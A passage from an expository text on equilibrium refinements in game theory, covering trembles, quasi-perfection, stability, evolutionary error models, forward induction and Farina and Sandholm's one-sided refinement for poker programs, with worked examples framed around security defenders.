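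Proper equilibrium rules out Stop and Left in both versions. Against Left, Down gives Player 1 a lower payoff than Up, so slips to Down must be much rarer than slips to Up, and Player 2 should play Right. Eric van Damme proved a general result, that a proper equilibrium of a table is sequential in every game tree with that table as its normal form. This result seems a better argument for properness than the one about taking care, since it doesn't depend on assumptions about the psychology of mistakes.

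Sequential equilibrium is slightly weaker than Selten's definition because a strategy has to be a best response only in the limit, not to the trembles along the way. A game with simultaneous moves has no unreached positions, so every Nash equilibrium is sequential, including Bottom and Right in Myerson's game. Hillas and Kohlberg report that the two definitions pick out the same strategies in almost all game trees. They differ only for exceptional payoffs, such as exact ties. Sequential equilibrium helps a defender by making explicit which mistakes are assumed more likely, so anyone who disagrees with a contingency plan can ask what value of q it relies on.

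### One's own mistakes and other people's

Selten's trembles affect every later decision, including the player's own, so they can justify handing over the job in van Damme's delegation game. Blume and Meier use the same game to explain *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, van Damme's alternative. Here, each move must belong to a plan that is a best response to the other players' trembles, assuming the player carries out the rest of the plan without error. Under that assumption, the player in the delegation game should do the job personally.

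Jean-François Mertens devised a voting game to argue that this is the better definition. Two players who want the same decision made vote in secret on who should make it. If both vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider. The decider does not learn whether the coin was used. In Hillas and Kohlberg's version, the right decision pays each player 10. A wrong one pays 0 to whoever made it and 1 to the other player.

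Suppose that Player 1 would decide wrongly with probability e₁ and Player 2 with probability e₂. If Player 2 votes for themselves, then Player 1 faces these chances of a wrong decision:

Player 1 votes for themselves: (e₁ + e₂)/2

Player 1 votes for Player 2: e₂.

If e₁ is at least as large as e₂, Player 1 should vote for Player 2. This holds even if Player 2 votes for Player 1, because the right decision is guaranteed when each votes for the other. The same reasoning applies to Player 2 if e₂ is at least as large as e₁. At least one of these conditions must hold, so in every perfect equilibrium of the game tree at least one player votes for the other. Yet voting for oneself and deciding correctly weakly dominates voting for the other player. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players vote for themselves and would decide correctly.

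Blume and Meier quote Mertens's view that the "quasi" concept is "far superior" to the original. The voting game does reveal an awkward assumption in Selten's definition, that the players agree about who is clumsier. But the strength of Mertens's case depends on what the trembles represent. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish between real mistakes and slight uncertainty about what other people will do. Quasi-perfection suits the second reading, because a player can be unsure about others without being unsure about their own plans. If the mistakes are real, though, a player who errs 5% of the time is right to vote for one who errs 1% of the time, since this cuts the chance of a wrong decision from 3% to 1%. A security force with unreliable procedures would therefore be unwise to assume that only the attacker can make mistakes.

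Ignoring one's own mistakes also has odd results in simpler cases. Blume and Meier consider a single player who can take a payoff of 1 immediately or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Going on is quasi-perfect because the player expects to choose correctly, but it risks a mistake for no gain. Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than the combined mistakes of everyone else. Under this compromise, the player takes the 1 immediately, and the player in the delegation game does the job personally.

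This compromise is always quasi-perfect, but it cannot always be perfect in Selten's sense, because in games like Mertens's no equilibrium satisfies both definitions. Etessami (2014) showed in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* that with three or more players, approximating either kind of equilibrium is essentially as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium, so computational difficulty does not decide between them either.

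### Surviving every tremble

All of these definitions require only that some suitable sequence of trembles supports the equilibrium. Kim (2014), in *Refinements of Perfect Equilibria*, objects that this is arbitrary, because an analyst can pick a favourable sequence and ignore unfavourable ones. Akira Okada's *strictly perfect equilibrium* (1981) removes that freedom by requiring the perturbed games to have equilibria that converge to the equilibrium in question, no matter how the minimum probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. Elon Kohlberg's *truly perfect equilibrium* is stricter still, because each player's strategy must be a best response to every sequence of fully mixed strategies that converges to the equilibrium. Kim proves that every truly perfect equilibrium is both strictly perfect and proper.

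The trouble is that some games have no equilibrium of either kind. Hillas and Kohlberg give an example from Kohlberg and Mertens.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player should play Top whatever the column player does. Against Top, the column player gets 2 from either column, so the better column depends only on the row player's mistakes. Left is better if the row player plays Middle by mistake more often than Bottom, and Right is better if Bottom is the more common mistake. No single strategy for the column player is right in both cases, so no equilibrium is strictly perfect.

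Removing dominated moves doesn't help, because the recommendation depends on which move the analyst deletes. Left weakly dominates Right if the analyst deletes Bottom, but Right weakly dominates Left if the analyst deletes Middle instead. Both deletions seem harmless, since the row player would never choose either move.

Kohlberg and Mertens concluded in 1986 that the solution of a game should be a set of equilibria. In their definition of *strategic stability*, a closed set of equilibria is stable if every game with sufficiently small trembles has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. In the example, the stable set contains two equilibria, Top with Left and Top with Right, and for any sufficiently small trembles the game has an equilibrium close to one of them.

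If the column player is a defender with two contingency plans, stability gives a firm prediction of what the attacker will do but doesn't determine which plan to prepare. This seems right to us, because the choice depends on which mistake is more likely, and the game's payoffs don't show that.

Kohlberg and Mertens saw their definition as a first attempt. Faruk Gul found a game in which a stable set does not give the same outcome as the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Stable sets can also consist of separate pieces, as the set above does. Mertens later changed the definition to fix these faults. He considered the collection of all pairs of a small perturbation and an equilibrium of the game perturbed in that way. A set is stable in his sense if it is the limit of a connected part of this collection that covers the small perturbations in a way no continuous deformation can undo. In the example,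 his stable set includes every mixture of Left and Right.

Govindan and Wilson (2025) propose three axioms to justify this technical definition in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*. They define a solution as a closed, connected set of Nash equilibria. The first axiom requires every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the game tree. The other two require that solutions stay the same when an analyst adds strategically irrelevant strategies or players.

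In the example above, suppose the row player has only Top, so the column player always gets 2. Adding a row that is worse for the row player and also gives the column player 2 in both columns is irrelevant, because a slip to it would give the column player no reason to prefer either column. Adding a row that gives the column player 1 on Left and 0 on Right is relevant, because even a tiny chance of a slip to it makes Left better.

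Govindan and Wilson prove that in game trees with generic payoffs (all but exceptional ones), any method of selecting solutions that satisfies the three axioms selects only outcomes that are stable in Mertens's sense. None of the axioms requires robustness to every tremble, yet together they imply it, so someone with no view about how people err can still defend stability. However, a game can have several stable outcomes, and the axioms do not determine which one to select.

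The first axiom is also relevant to the dispute about quasi-perfection. Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to use sequential equilibrium, but their proof needs quasi-perfection, which is stronger. They could not use Selten's perfect equilibrium instead, because Mertens gives an example in which every perfect equilibrium uses dominated strategies, so stability would violate the axiom.

With stronger versions of the two irrelevance axioms, Govindan and Wilson obtain a different concept, *essentiality*, which tests solutions against small changes in payoffs as well as slips. That would suit a defender who may be slightly wrong about what the attacker wants. But essentiality can admit weakly dominated strategies, and Govindan and Wilson say they are not entirely satisfied with the stronger axiom on dominated strategies.

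A defender who has data on attackers' mistakes may not need any of these refinements. Hillas and Kohlberg reject the view that rational play makes sense only if errors are possible. They point out that an analyst who knows the error probabilities can write them into the game and solve it as usual.

### Populations that keep making mistakes

Economists have also used small errors to predict which equilibrium a large population will settle on. In these models, people usually do whatever would have worked best last time, rather than reasoning their way to an equilibrium, and occasionally do something else. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and Young in a separate paper, showed in 1993 that such errors can single out one equilibrium in the long run, even when an error-free population would stay forever at any of several equilibria it reached.

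In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) examined how much this result depends on the errors. In their example, everyone in a population plays the following game against everyone else each period. We call the two moves High and Safe.

| | High | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Safe | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

High is the best response if fewer than about 40% of the others played Safe in the previous period, and Safe is the best response if more did. Without errors, the population therefore ends up all High or all Safe, depending on where it starts, and stays there.

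Now suppose that each person makes the wrong choice with probability ε. In a population of 100, about 40 people must err at once to move everyone from High to Safe, but about 60 must err at once to move them back. If ε is 1%, the chance that a particular 40 people all err is 10⁻⁸⁰, while for a particular 60 it is 10⁻¹²⁰. The number of ways to choose the group doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same for 40 people as for 60. The population is therefore far more likely to leave High than to leave Safe. As ε goes to zero, the share of time it spends at Safe approaches 100%, even though everyone would be better off at High.

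Bergin and Lipman point out that this assumes the same error rate everywhere. If errors are experiments, people already earning 8 have little reason to try something else. Suppose the error rate is ε when Safe is the best response, but εᵅ when High is. The chance of leaving High is then roughly ε⁴⁰ᵅ, and the chance of leaving Safe is roughly ε⁶⁰. In a large population, the prediction switches to High if α is greater than 3/2. For example, with α = 2 and ε = 1%, people at High make an error once in 10,000 choices, and the chance that a particular 40 of them do so together falls to 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

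Their theorem applies this idea to any process with finitely many states. If error rates can vary from state to state, arbitrarily small rates can bring the long-run behaviour as close as desired to any long-run prediction that is possible without errors. These predictions include any mixture of the stable outcomes. Assuming only that errors are small therefore rules out none of them, and any sharper prediction depends on an assumption about how the error rates vary.

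One reply is to restrict how much the error rates can vary. Bergin and Lipman acknowledge that the 1993 results survive if the error rates stay in fixed proportion as they shrink. The reversal requires errors at High to become infinitely rarer than errors at Safe. But this is reassuring only in the limit. If people err 1% of the time at Safe and 0.1% at High, the chance that a particular 60 people all err at Safe is 10⁻¹²⁰, the same as the chance that a particular 40 all err at High. At these realistic error rates, a tenfold difference is enough to cancel Safe's advantage.

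Another reply is to explain where the error rates come from. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, let players reduce their chance of a mistake through effort. Players weigh this effort against the loss from a mistake, which makes errors rarer in the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In the example this is Safe, the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to play either move. A mistake lowers a player's payoff from 8 to 4 when everyone else plays High, and from 6 to 0 when everyone else plays Safe. People should therefore be more careful at Safe, which strengthens the original prediction.

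The disagreement is partly about what makes mistakes rarer. In Bergin and Lipman's example, people make fewer mistakes when they are earning more, whereas in van Damme and Weibull's model they make fewer when a mistake would lose them more. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from this attention to losses rather than from the effort of avoiding mistakes. Experiments and accidents may well differ here, since people experiment to find something better but try to avoid accidents because of what they would lose.

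A third reply, *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, studies populations in which people interact only with their neighbours. It shows that for any given pattern of error rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only long-run prediction once the population is large enough. How large it has to be depends on the pattern, so error rates can still affect the prediction for a population of a fixed size.

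## Whether an unexpected move is a slip or a choice

The definitions so far fix the pattern of mistakes before play begins, but a defender often has to interpret an odd move after an attacker has made it. In Selten's model, the move is a tremble, which the economist Gisèle Umbhauer compares to pushing the wrong button through distraction. Trembles are independent, so a slip gives no information about what the player will do next. A defender who accepts this has no reason to change the patrol after an attack on the wrong target. But an odd move can also come from bad reasoning, a deliberate plan or unfamiliar goals, and each of these would affect what the attacker does next.

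### Repeated mistakes in the centipede game

The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is the usual test of whether mistakes are independent. Two players take turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or let it continue. This version has six turns.

| Turn | Who moves | Payoffs to Players 1 and 2 if the mover stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
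| 3 | Player 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 5, 3 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 4, 6 |
| Nobody stops | | 7, 5 |

At turn 6, Player 2 should stop, because 6 is better than 5. Player 1 can foresee this and should stop at turn 5, taking 5 rather than 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so Player 1 should stop immediately and take 1, although both players would do better if the game reached turn 3.

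Suppose that the game has somehow reached turn 4, so Player 1 has gone on twice. Player 2 can stop for 4. If Player 2 goes on instead, the payoff is 3 if Player 1 then stops, and 6 if Player 1 goes on yet again and Player 2 stops at turn 6. Let q be the probability that Player 1 goes on again. Going on is worth

3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q,

which is more than 4 if q is above 1/3.

If Player 1 slips independently 1% of the time, q is still 1%. Player 2 must believe that Player 1 has slipped twice, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and is no more likely than before to slip a third time. As the chance of a slip goes to zero, so does q, and in a longer game this would be true even after 50 such slips.

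This is hard to accept. Suppose Player 2 initially saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that Player 1 always goes on. Such a player is certain to go on twice, while an ordinary player has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so by slipping. After seeing two such moves, Player 2 should be about 91% sure that Player 1 always goes on, and should therefore go on too. The argument gets stronger as slips get rarer. If ordinary players slip once in 1,000 turns, the figure rises to 99.9%.

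Ken Binmore's criticism of trembles depends on the difference between errors of execution and errors of thought, which correspond to the slips and misjudgements in the patrol example. A player who continues because of faulty reasoning will probably reason the same way next time. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that a model of a player must allow for irrational behaviour, because a rational player stays on the predicted path only after considering what would happen off it. If a player leaves the path, the others would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality.

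Some economists have tried to model errors of thought directly. Ayres (1998), in *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection*, supposes that players sometimes confuse one position with a similar one and make a move suited to the wrong position. Such confusion could easily recur, but Ayres assumes for simplicity that nobody makes more than one mistake per game. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* models players who look ahead but allow a small probability that others will reach a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, that is enough to overturn the prediction that nobody cooperates. Wang, an economist at Xiamen University, notes that people who go on may be maximising their expected payoffs, given what they believe about their opponents, rather than making a mistake.

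Selten assumed that trembles at different information sets are independent in order to rule out correlated mistakes, as Fudenberg and colleagues note. His theory concerns players who are known to be rational. Such players make no errors of reasoning, so an unexpected move can only be an accident. An analyst who suspects that some players reason badly can include them in the game, as the calculation with odds of 1 in 1,000 does.

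Hillas and Kohlberg offer a defence that doesn't rely on trembles. If a rational player would never make a certain move, it hardly matters what the others would do after it, because rational players will never find out. They concede that this argument is most convincing when the move is obviously bad, such as giving up a certain 3 for at most 2. In the centipede game, continuing at turn 1 could earn Player 1 as much as 7, so whether it is irrational depends on how Player 2 would respond.

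Binmore illustrates this with a three-turn centipede. In one of its Nash equilibria, Player 1 stops immediately but Player 2 plans to go on with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, going on and then stopping at turn 3 would earn Player 1 an average of 1/3 × 3 = 1, the same as stopping at once, so going on would not have been a mistake.

A defender can dismiss a single missed turning as an accident. But if an attacker has twice spent a week preparing to hit the less valuable target, the defender should consider a third attempt likely.

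### Unexpected moves as messages

A player may also make an unexpected move on purpose, as part of a plan the others hadn't considered. In this game, Player 1 can either stop or go on to a second stage, where both players choose at the same time.

| Player 1's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Go on, then Up | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go on, then Down | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Down and Right form an equilibrium of the second stage. If Player 1 expects that equilibrium, stopping is best, and this outcome is subgame perfect. If Player 1 went on anyway, Player 2 would treat the move as an accident and still expect Player 1 to play Down.

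But Player 1 has given up a guaranteed payoff of 2 by going on. Down yields at most 1, so a rational Player 1 who goes on must be planning to play Up. Player 2 should therefore play Left, and Player 1 should go on and get 4. This is *forward induction*, interpreting a player's past moves on the assumption that they were rational. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, build part of this idea into their requirements for a stable solution. One requirement is iterated dominance, which applies here because stopping dominates going on and then playing Down.

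How far Player 2 should trust this inference depends on how common accidents are. If p is the probability of Up after Player 1 goes on, Left is worth p to Player 2 and Right is worth 4(1 − p). Left is better only if p is above 80%, so Player 2 should play Right if more than one in five of these unexpected moves ends in Down.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps applied similar reasoning to *signalling games*, in which a sender with private information acts first and a receiver responds. In their best-known example, the sender is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. The receiver sees what the sender has for breakfast and then decides whether to start a fight. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender, and avoiding a fight is worth 2.

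| Sender's payoff | No fight | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Surly, beer | 3 | 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimp or for leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise.

In one equilibrium, everyone eats quiche. The receiver leaves quiche eaters alone, because 90% of them are surly, but plans to fight anyone who drinks beer. A surly sender gets 2 from quiche and would get only 1 from beer. Fighting a beer drinker makes sense only if the receiver believes the drinker is at least as likely to be a wimp as to be surly. Trembles can justify that belief if a wimp is at least nine times as likely as a surly sender to order beer by mistake.

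Myerson's rule that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff doesn't remove this equilibrium either. Before senders learn their type, a plan in which only the wimp orders beer lowers the average payoff by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, because the wimp's payoff falls from 3 to 0. A plan in which only the surly sender orders beer lowers it by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The rule therefore makes the wimp's mistake much more common, as the receiver's plan requires.

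*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposes the *intuitive criterion*, under which the receiver instead considers who could gain from the unexpected message. A wimp gets 3 in the quiche equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, even without a fight. A surly sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. The receiver should therefore conclude that anyone who drinks beer is surly, and should not fight. Surly senders would then switch to beer, so the quiche equilibrium fails the criterion, while the equilibrium in which everyone drinks beer survives.

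This argument wrongly assumes that wimps can keep their payoff of 3. Once surly senders switch to beer, the receiver can infer that anyone who chooses quiche is a wimp and will fight them, leaving them with only 1. Wimps would therefore do better with beer too. The conclusion still holds in this example, because the receiver should leave beer drinkers alone even if all the wimps join them. In general, though, the receiver can't rule out a type of sender merely because the message would have been unprofitable for that type under the old equilibrium.

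A defender who treats an odd move as a choice should ask which kind of attacker could gain from it. If an intruder sets off an alarm on a worthless machine, the only kind who gains may be one who wants to draw guards away from another machine. This reading assumes a clever attacker, so it is of little use against one who pressed the wrong key.

### Doubts about payoffs in place of trembles

Fudenberg and colleagues replace trembles with small doubts about what the players want. Chance first selects one of several versions of the game, which have the same possible moves but can have different payoffs. With probability close to one, the payoffs are those the analyst has written down. They then ask which equilibria survive as the probability of every other version shrinks to zero. They require each player to have only one best response in the games along the way, apart from plans that make no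 difference to anyone, so an equilibrium that survives has unusually strong support.

The result depends on what each player knows. In the market-entry game, the monopolist's threat to fight fails subgame perfection because sharing would pay 50 and fighting nothing. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the market is unusual, meaning that the rival gains by entering whatever the monopolist does, and the monopolist does better by fighting. Only the rival knows which kind of market it is, and the rival enters only if it is unusual. The monopolist should therefore respond to entry by fighting. A rival in an ordinary market would lose 10 by entering, so it stays out. This works however unlikely the unusual market is, because the monopolist responds only after the rival has entered.

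Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this general kind can support *every* Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, so an analyst who accepts such doubts cannot use any refinement to reject one. They recognise that this is a broad class of doubts, since it lets one player know more about another's payoffs than that player does. This can happen in security, however. An attacker who has found a flaw in a substation knows something about the defender's losses that the defender doesn't.

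Fewer equilibria survive if players have private information only about their own payoffs and a player's type reveals nothing about anyone else's. The monopolist now knows that sharing pays more, so the threat to fight fails again. But some equilibria that are not subgame perfect still survive. In van Damme's game where Player 1 can stop for 2 or go on, Selten's independent trembles in the tree ruled out the equilibrium of Stop and Right, because reaching Bottom took two separate mistakes. With doubts about payoffs, a single cause can explain both moves, since a Player 1 who goes on may have unusual payoffs and may therefore also play Bottom. Fudenberg and colleagues say that equilibria like this correspond to inferring that a player who has deviated once will probably deviate again. This inference is close to Binmore's complaint, but it doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

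An odd move by one player can also be evidence about another, for example if they attended the same school or had similar teachers. This suggests that when one member of a group attacks unexpectedly, a defender should change the forecast for the rest.

Each Nash equilibrium needs its own pattern of doubts, so these results do not make all Nash equilibria equally plausible. They also do not explain cooperation in the centipede game. Because the doubts vanish in the limit, they can support only outcomes that were already Nash equilibria, and in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game Player 1 stops immediately. Earlier work on reputation kept the doubt fixed and made the game longer, which can produce outcomes that are not equilibria of the original game.

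A defender's doubts don't vanish, and they can matter a great deal after one attack. Suppose that the guard in the patrol example spends just under two thirds of the time at A. The defender is 98% sure that the attackers value A at 2 and B at 1, but allows a 2% chance that they value B at 3. Either kind of attacker hits the wrong target 5% of the time. The attackers then hit B. The probability that they value B at 3 rises to

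(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%.

If the same group may attack again, the defender can either keep the patrol as it is or cut the guard's share of time at A to just under two fifths, which would lead both kinds of attacker to aim for A.

| Guard's share of time at A | Expected loss before the attack on B | Expected loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 2/3 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Just under 2/5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

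A defender who was certain of the attackers' payoffs would call the attack a slip and keep the same patrol, but a defender with a 2% doubt about those payoffs would have good reason to change the patrol.

### Assuming only the mistake that was seen

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, takes a more conservative approach. Selten's definition makes every move possible, including many that have nothing to do with what the opponent just did. Ganzfried thinks this goes too far. If an opponent has made one irrational move, a player should assume that the opponent is otherwise as rational as that move allows. (One-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, the nearest earlier concept, still requires the opponent to tremble on every move.)

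In the simplest case, Player 1 has private information t and makes a move, and Player 2 sees the move but not the information. If Player 2 has seen move a, Ganzfried adds a single constraint to the game:

Σₜ σ₁(t, a) ≥ ε,

where σ₁(t, a) is the probability that Player 1 makes move a when holding information t. Player 1 must therefore make the observed move at least occasionally, but can choose when to make it, and need not make any other mistake. An *observable perfect equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these constrained games as ε goes to zero. It is always a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and unlike the other refinements, it depends on what Player 2 has seen. In two-player zero-sum games, one always exists and a computer can find it efficiently.

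Ganzfried's example is a small poker game. Both players put in $0.50. Player 1 then receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and bets $0, $1 or $2. Player 2 can't see the hand, and calls the bet or folds. In equilibrium, Player 1 always bets $2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, Player 1 bets $2 two thirds of the time and $0 the rest of the time. Player 2 calls a $2 bet a third of the time.

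Player 1 never bets $1 in equilibrium, so Player 2's response to that bet only has to give Player 1 no reason to make it. Any calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 does this. Trembling-hand, quasi-perfect and proper equilibrium all allow the whole range, which can be supported by assuming that slips to a $1 bet are twice as common with winning hands as with losing ones. Player 2 is then indifferent between calling and folding.

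Observable perfect equilibrium gives exactly 5/9. If Player 2 calls a $1 bet with probability α, the bet costs Player 1 the following amounts compared with the best play:

with a winning hand: 2/3 − α

with a losing hand: 2α − 1.

Player 1 must sometimes bet $1, and will do so with whichever hand makes the bet less costly. If α, the probability that Player 2 calls, is below 5/9, Player 1 bets with the losing hand, so Player 2 should always call. If α is above 5/9, Player 1 bets with the winning hand, so Player 2 should always fold. Both cases are inconsistent, because always calling would make α equal to 1 and always folding would make it 0. The two hands are equally costly to bet only when α is 5/9, where each costs Player 1 1/9. Player 2 gains the same amount because the game is zero-sum.

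| Chance that Player 2 calls a $1 bet | Player 2's gain if the hand is winning | Player 2's gain if the hand is losing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 1 |

Among the equilibrium responses, 5/9 therefore gives Player 2 the largest guaranteed gain from the mistake. Ganzfried also considers the case for 1/2. Someone who bets $1 may not know that $2 is better. This error of thought would support 1/2, which is the right response in a game where $1 is the only bet allowed.

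Binmore's objection applies here too. A defender who assumes that the opponent is as rational as possible expects no further mistakes, however many the opponent has already made. In the centipede, Player 2 would still expect Player 1 to stop at turn 5. In poker, an opponent who bets $1 may well be equally likely to do so with either hand. Always calling would then gain Player 2 an average of 1/3, three times as much as calling with probability 5/9. But if the opponent bets $1 only with winning hands, always calling loses 1/3 each time.

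Ganzfried accepts that a player with any record of the opponent's past play should use it, and proposes the concept for players who have none. This division seems right to us. A defender facing an unknown attacker can reasonably choose a response that gains something whatever the reason for the odd move. But if the same attacker has made several odd moves, a defender who still assumes that each one is the last is ignoring evidence.

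## Strategies for an exact player facing an error-prone one

A poker program never makes a move by mistake, but its human opponent might. Selten's definition assumes that both players tremble, which is odd for such a match. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, propose a definition for two-player zero-sum games between an exact player, which they call the machine, and an imperfect one.

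### Safe against mistakes, but poor at using them

In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, known as the *value* of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least this much against any opponent, and exactly this much against one who also plays an equilibrium strategy. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for games such as chess and poker, calls this guarantee "perfect defence". The player needs no error model, because the guarantee holds whatever mistakes the opponent makes.

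But the guarantee is only a minimum. In a small game from Farina and Sandholm, Black moves first and White replies only if Black blunders.

| Black's move | White's reply | Payoff to Black | Payoff to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (none) | 1 | −1 |
| Blunder | Weak | 0 | 0 |
| Blunder | Strong | −5 | 5 |

Black should make the sound move whatever White plans. White's turn is then never reached, so planning the weak reply to a blunder is part of a Nash equilibrium. If Black does blunder, the weak reply earns White 0, while the strong one would have earned 5. The weak reply is safe, because 0 is still better than the −1 White gets when Black plays soundly, but it gives up most of what White could have gained from the blunder.

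Working backwards would solve this game, but games with hidden information often have too few subgames for that. Discarding dominated strategies doesn't solve the problem either, as Farina shows with a variant of Guess-the-Ace in which Player 1 can choose to pay the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing that the top card is the ace of spades is no longer dominated, because Player 1 might pay only after that particular wrong guess. Player 2 can therefore make this unlikely guess in the hope that Player 1 pays anyway. Trembles rule this out, since Player 1 would pay after a wrong guess only by making a further mistake.

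Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) write in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that poker leaves so much room for later mistakes that very few strategies are dominated. They add that Libratus, the first program to beat top specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, used no equilibrium refinement to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

### Only the opponent trembles

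In a *one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium*, only the imperfect player trembles. That player makes every move with positive probability and otherwise plans as in van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium. The exact player chooses an ordinary best response. The equilibrium is the limit of these strategy pairs as the trembles shrink to zero.

To compute one, Farina and Sandholm describe strategies by *sequences*. A sequence is the list of moves that a player makes on the way to some point in the game tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Let x be the exact player's strategy, y the imperfect player's, and u(x, y) the exact player's expected payoff. The problem is to find

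max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

subject to y(σ) ≥ ε^|σ| for every sequence σ of the imperfect player,

where |σ| is the number of moves in the sequence. If ε is 1%, a sequence of one move must have a probability of at least 1%, and a sequence of two moves at least 0.01%. The exact player has no such minimums.

As ε goes to zero, the solutions lead to a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium. Farina and Sandholm prove that every two-player zero-sum game has one, provided that the players never forget what they knew or did. They also prove that it is always a Nash equilibrium, so the exact player keeps the full guarantee. In the small game, Black must now blunder with probability at least ε. If Black blunders exactly that often, White's expected payoffs are

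Strong reply: −(1 − ε) + 5ε

Weak reply: −(1 − ε).

White therefore plans the strong reply, however small ε is.

### Why longer sequences need smaller minimums

Farina and Sandholm found that giving every sequence the same minimum probability, ε, can lead to absurd strategies, although this rule is simpler and the imperfect player still reaches every part of the tree. In their example, Black can stop and get 2, or continue. If Black continues, White chooses Quiet, which gives both players 0, or Risky, which lets Black choose between Good and Bad. Good gives Black 1 and White −1, while Bad gives Black −2 and White 2.

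After Risky, Black should choose Good. White should therefore choose Quiet, and Black should stop at the start. But suppose that every sequence has a minimum probability of 1%. "Continue, then Good" and "continue, then Bad" must each reach 1%. Black wants to continue as rarely as possible, because stopping is worth more than anything that can follow, and the cheapest way to satisfy both minimums is to give each sequence exactly 1%. Black then plays Bad half the time after continuing, so Risky is worth

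1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 2 = 0.5

to White, and White chooses it. Reducing ε doesn't help, because both sequences shrink together. The limit is not even subgame perfect.

With the minimum ε^|σ|, Black must play "continue" at least 1% of the time but "continue, then Bad" only 0.01% of the time. Black can now play Good 99% of the time after continuing. Risky is then worth about −0.97 to White, who goes back to Quiet.

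Binmore's point that blunders tend to recur doesn't justify the uniform minimum. Black plays Bad half the time only because two sequences must each have the same small probability, not because of any evidence about Black.

### Empty threats outside zero-sum games

Farina and Sandholm warn against using their definition in games that are not zero-sum, where it can fail to remove empty threats. Their example works like the market-entry game, in which a monopolist threatens a price war that would hurt both firms. Suppose that the rival is the exact player and only the monopolist trembles. If the monopolist plans to fight but shares by mistake with probability ε, entering is worth

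40ε − 10(1 − ε)

to the rival. This is negative if ε is below 20%, so the rival stays out. Since the rival never enters by mistake, the monopolist never has to carry out the threat, and planning to fight remains a best response. If the rival could also enter by mistake, the monopolist would have to plan to share.

Such threats cannot arise in zero-sum games, because no move in a zero-sum game hurts both players. But in a security game that is not zero-sum, a defender who treated only the attacker as fallible could give in to a threat the attacker would have no reason to carry out.

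### Computing the refinements

For a long time, methods for computing trembling-hand refinements worked in theory but not in practice. They solved the game with a single value of ε, small enough to guarantee the right limit. For a version of Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with a very small deck, this value was around 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm instead start with a much larger ε, solve the game and check whether the same kind of solution stays optimal for every smaller ε. If it doesn't, they reduce ε and try again. In their tests, ε never had to fall below one millionth, and the method was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

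The problem is even easier to solve when only the opponent trembles, because ε then affects the value of each of the exact player's strategies but not which strategies are allowed. A solution for one value of ε is therefore still allowed when ε shrinks, so the solver can start from it. When both players tremble, changing ε also changes which strategies are allowed.

The table shows how long Farina and Sandholm's computation took to find a strategy for Player 1 in six games. In Goofspiel the players bid cards for prizes, and in Liar's Dice they bluff about hidden dice. The last game is the final betting round of a hand that Libratus played against professionals, with fewer bet sizes than Libratus considered.

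| Game | Possible endings | One-sided | Quasi-perfect | Selten's perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 5,500 | 0.2 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 32,724 | 1.6 s | 5.8 s | 12.7 s |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8.4 s | 42.7 s | 1 min 36 s |
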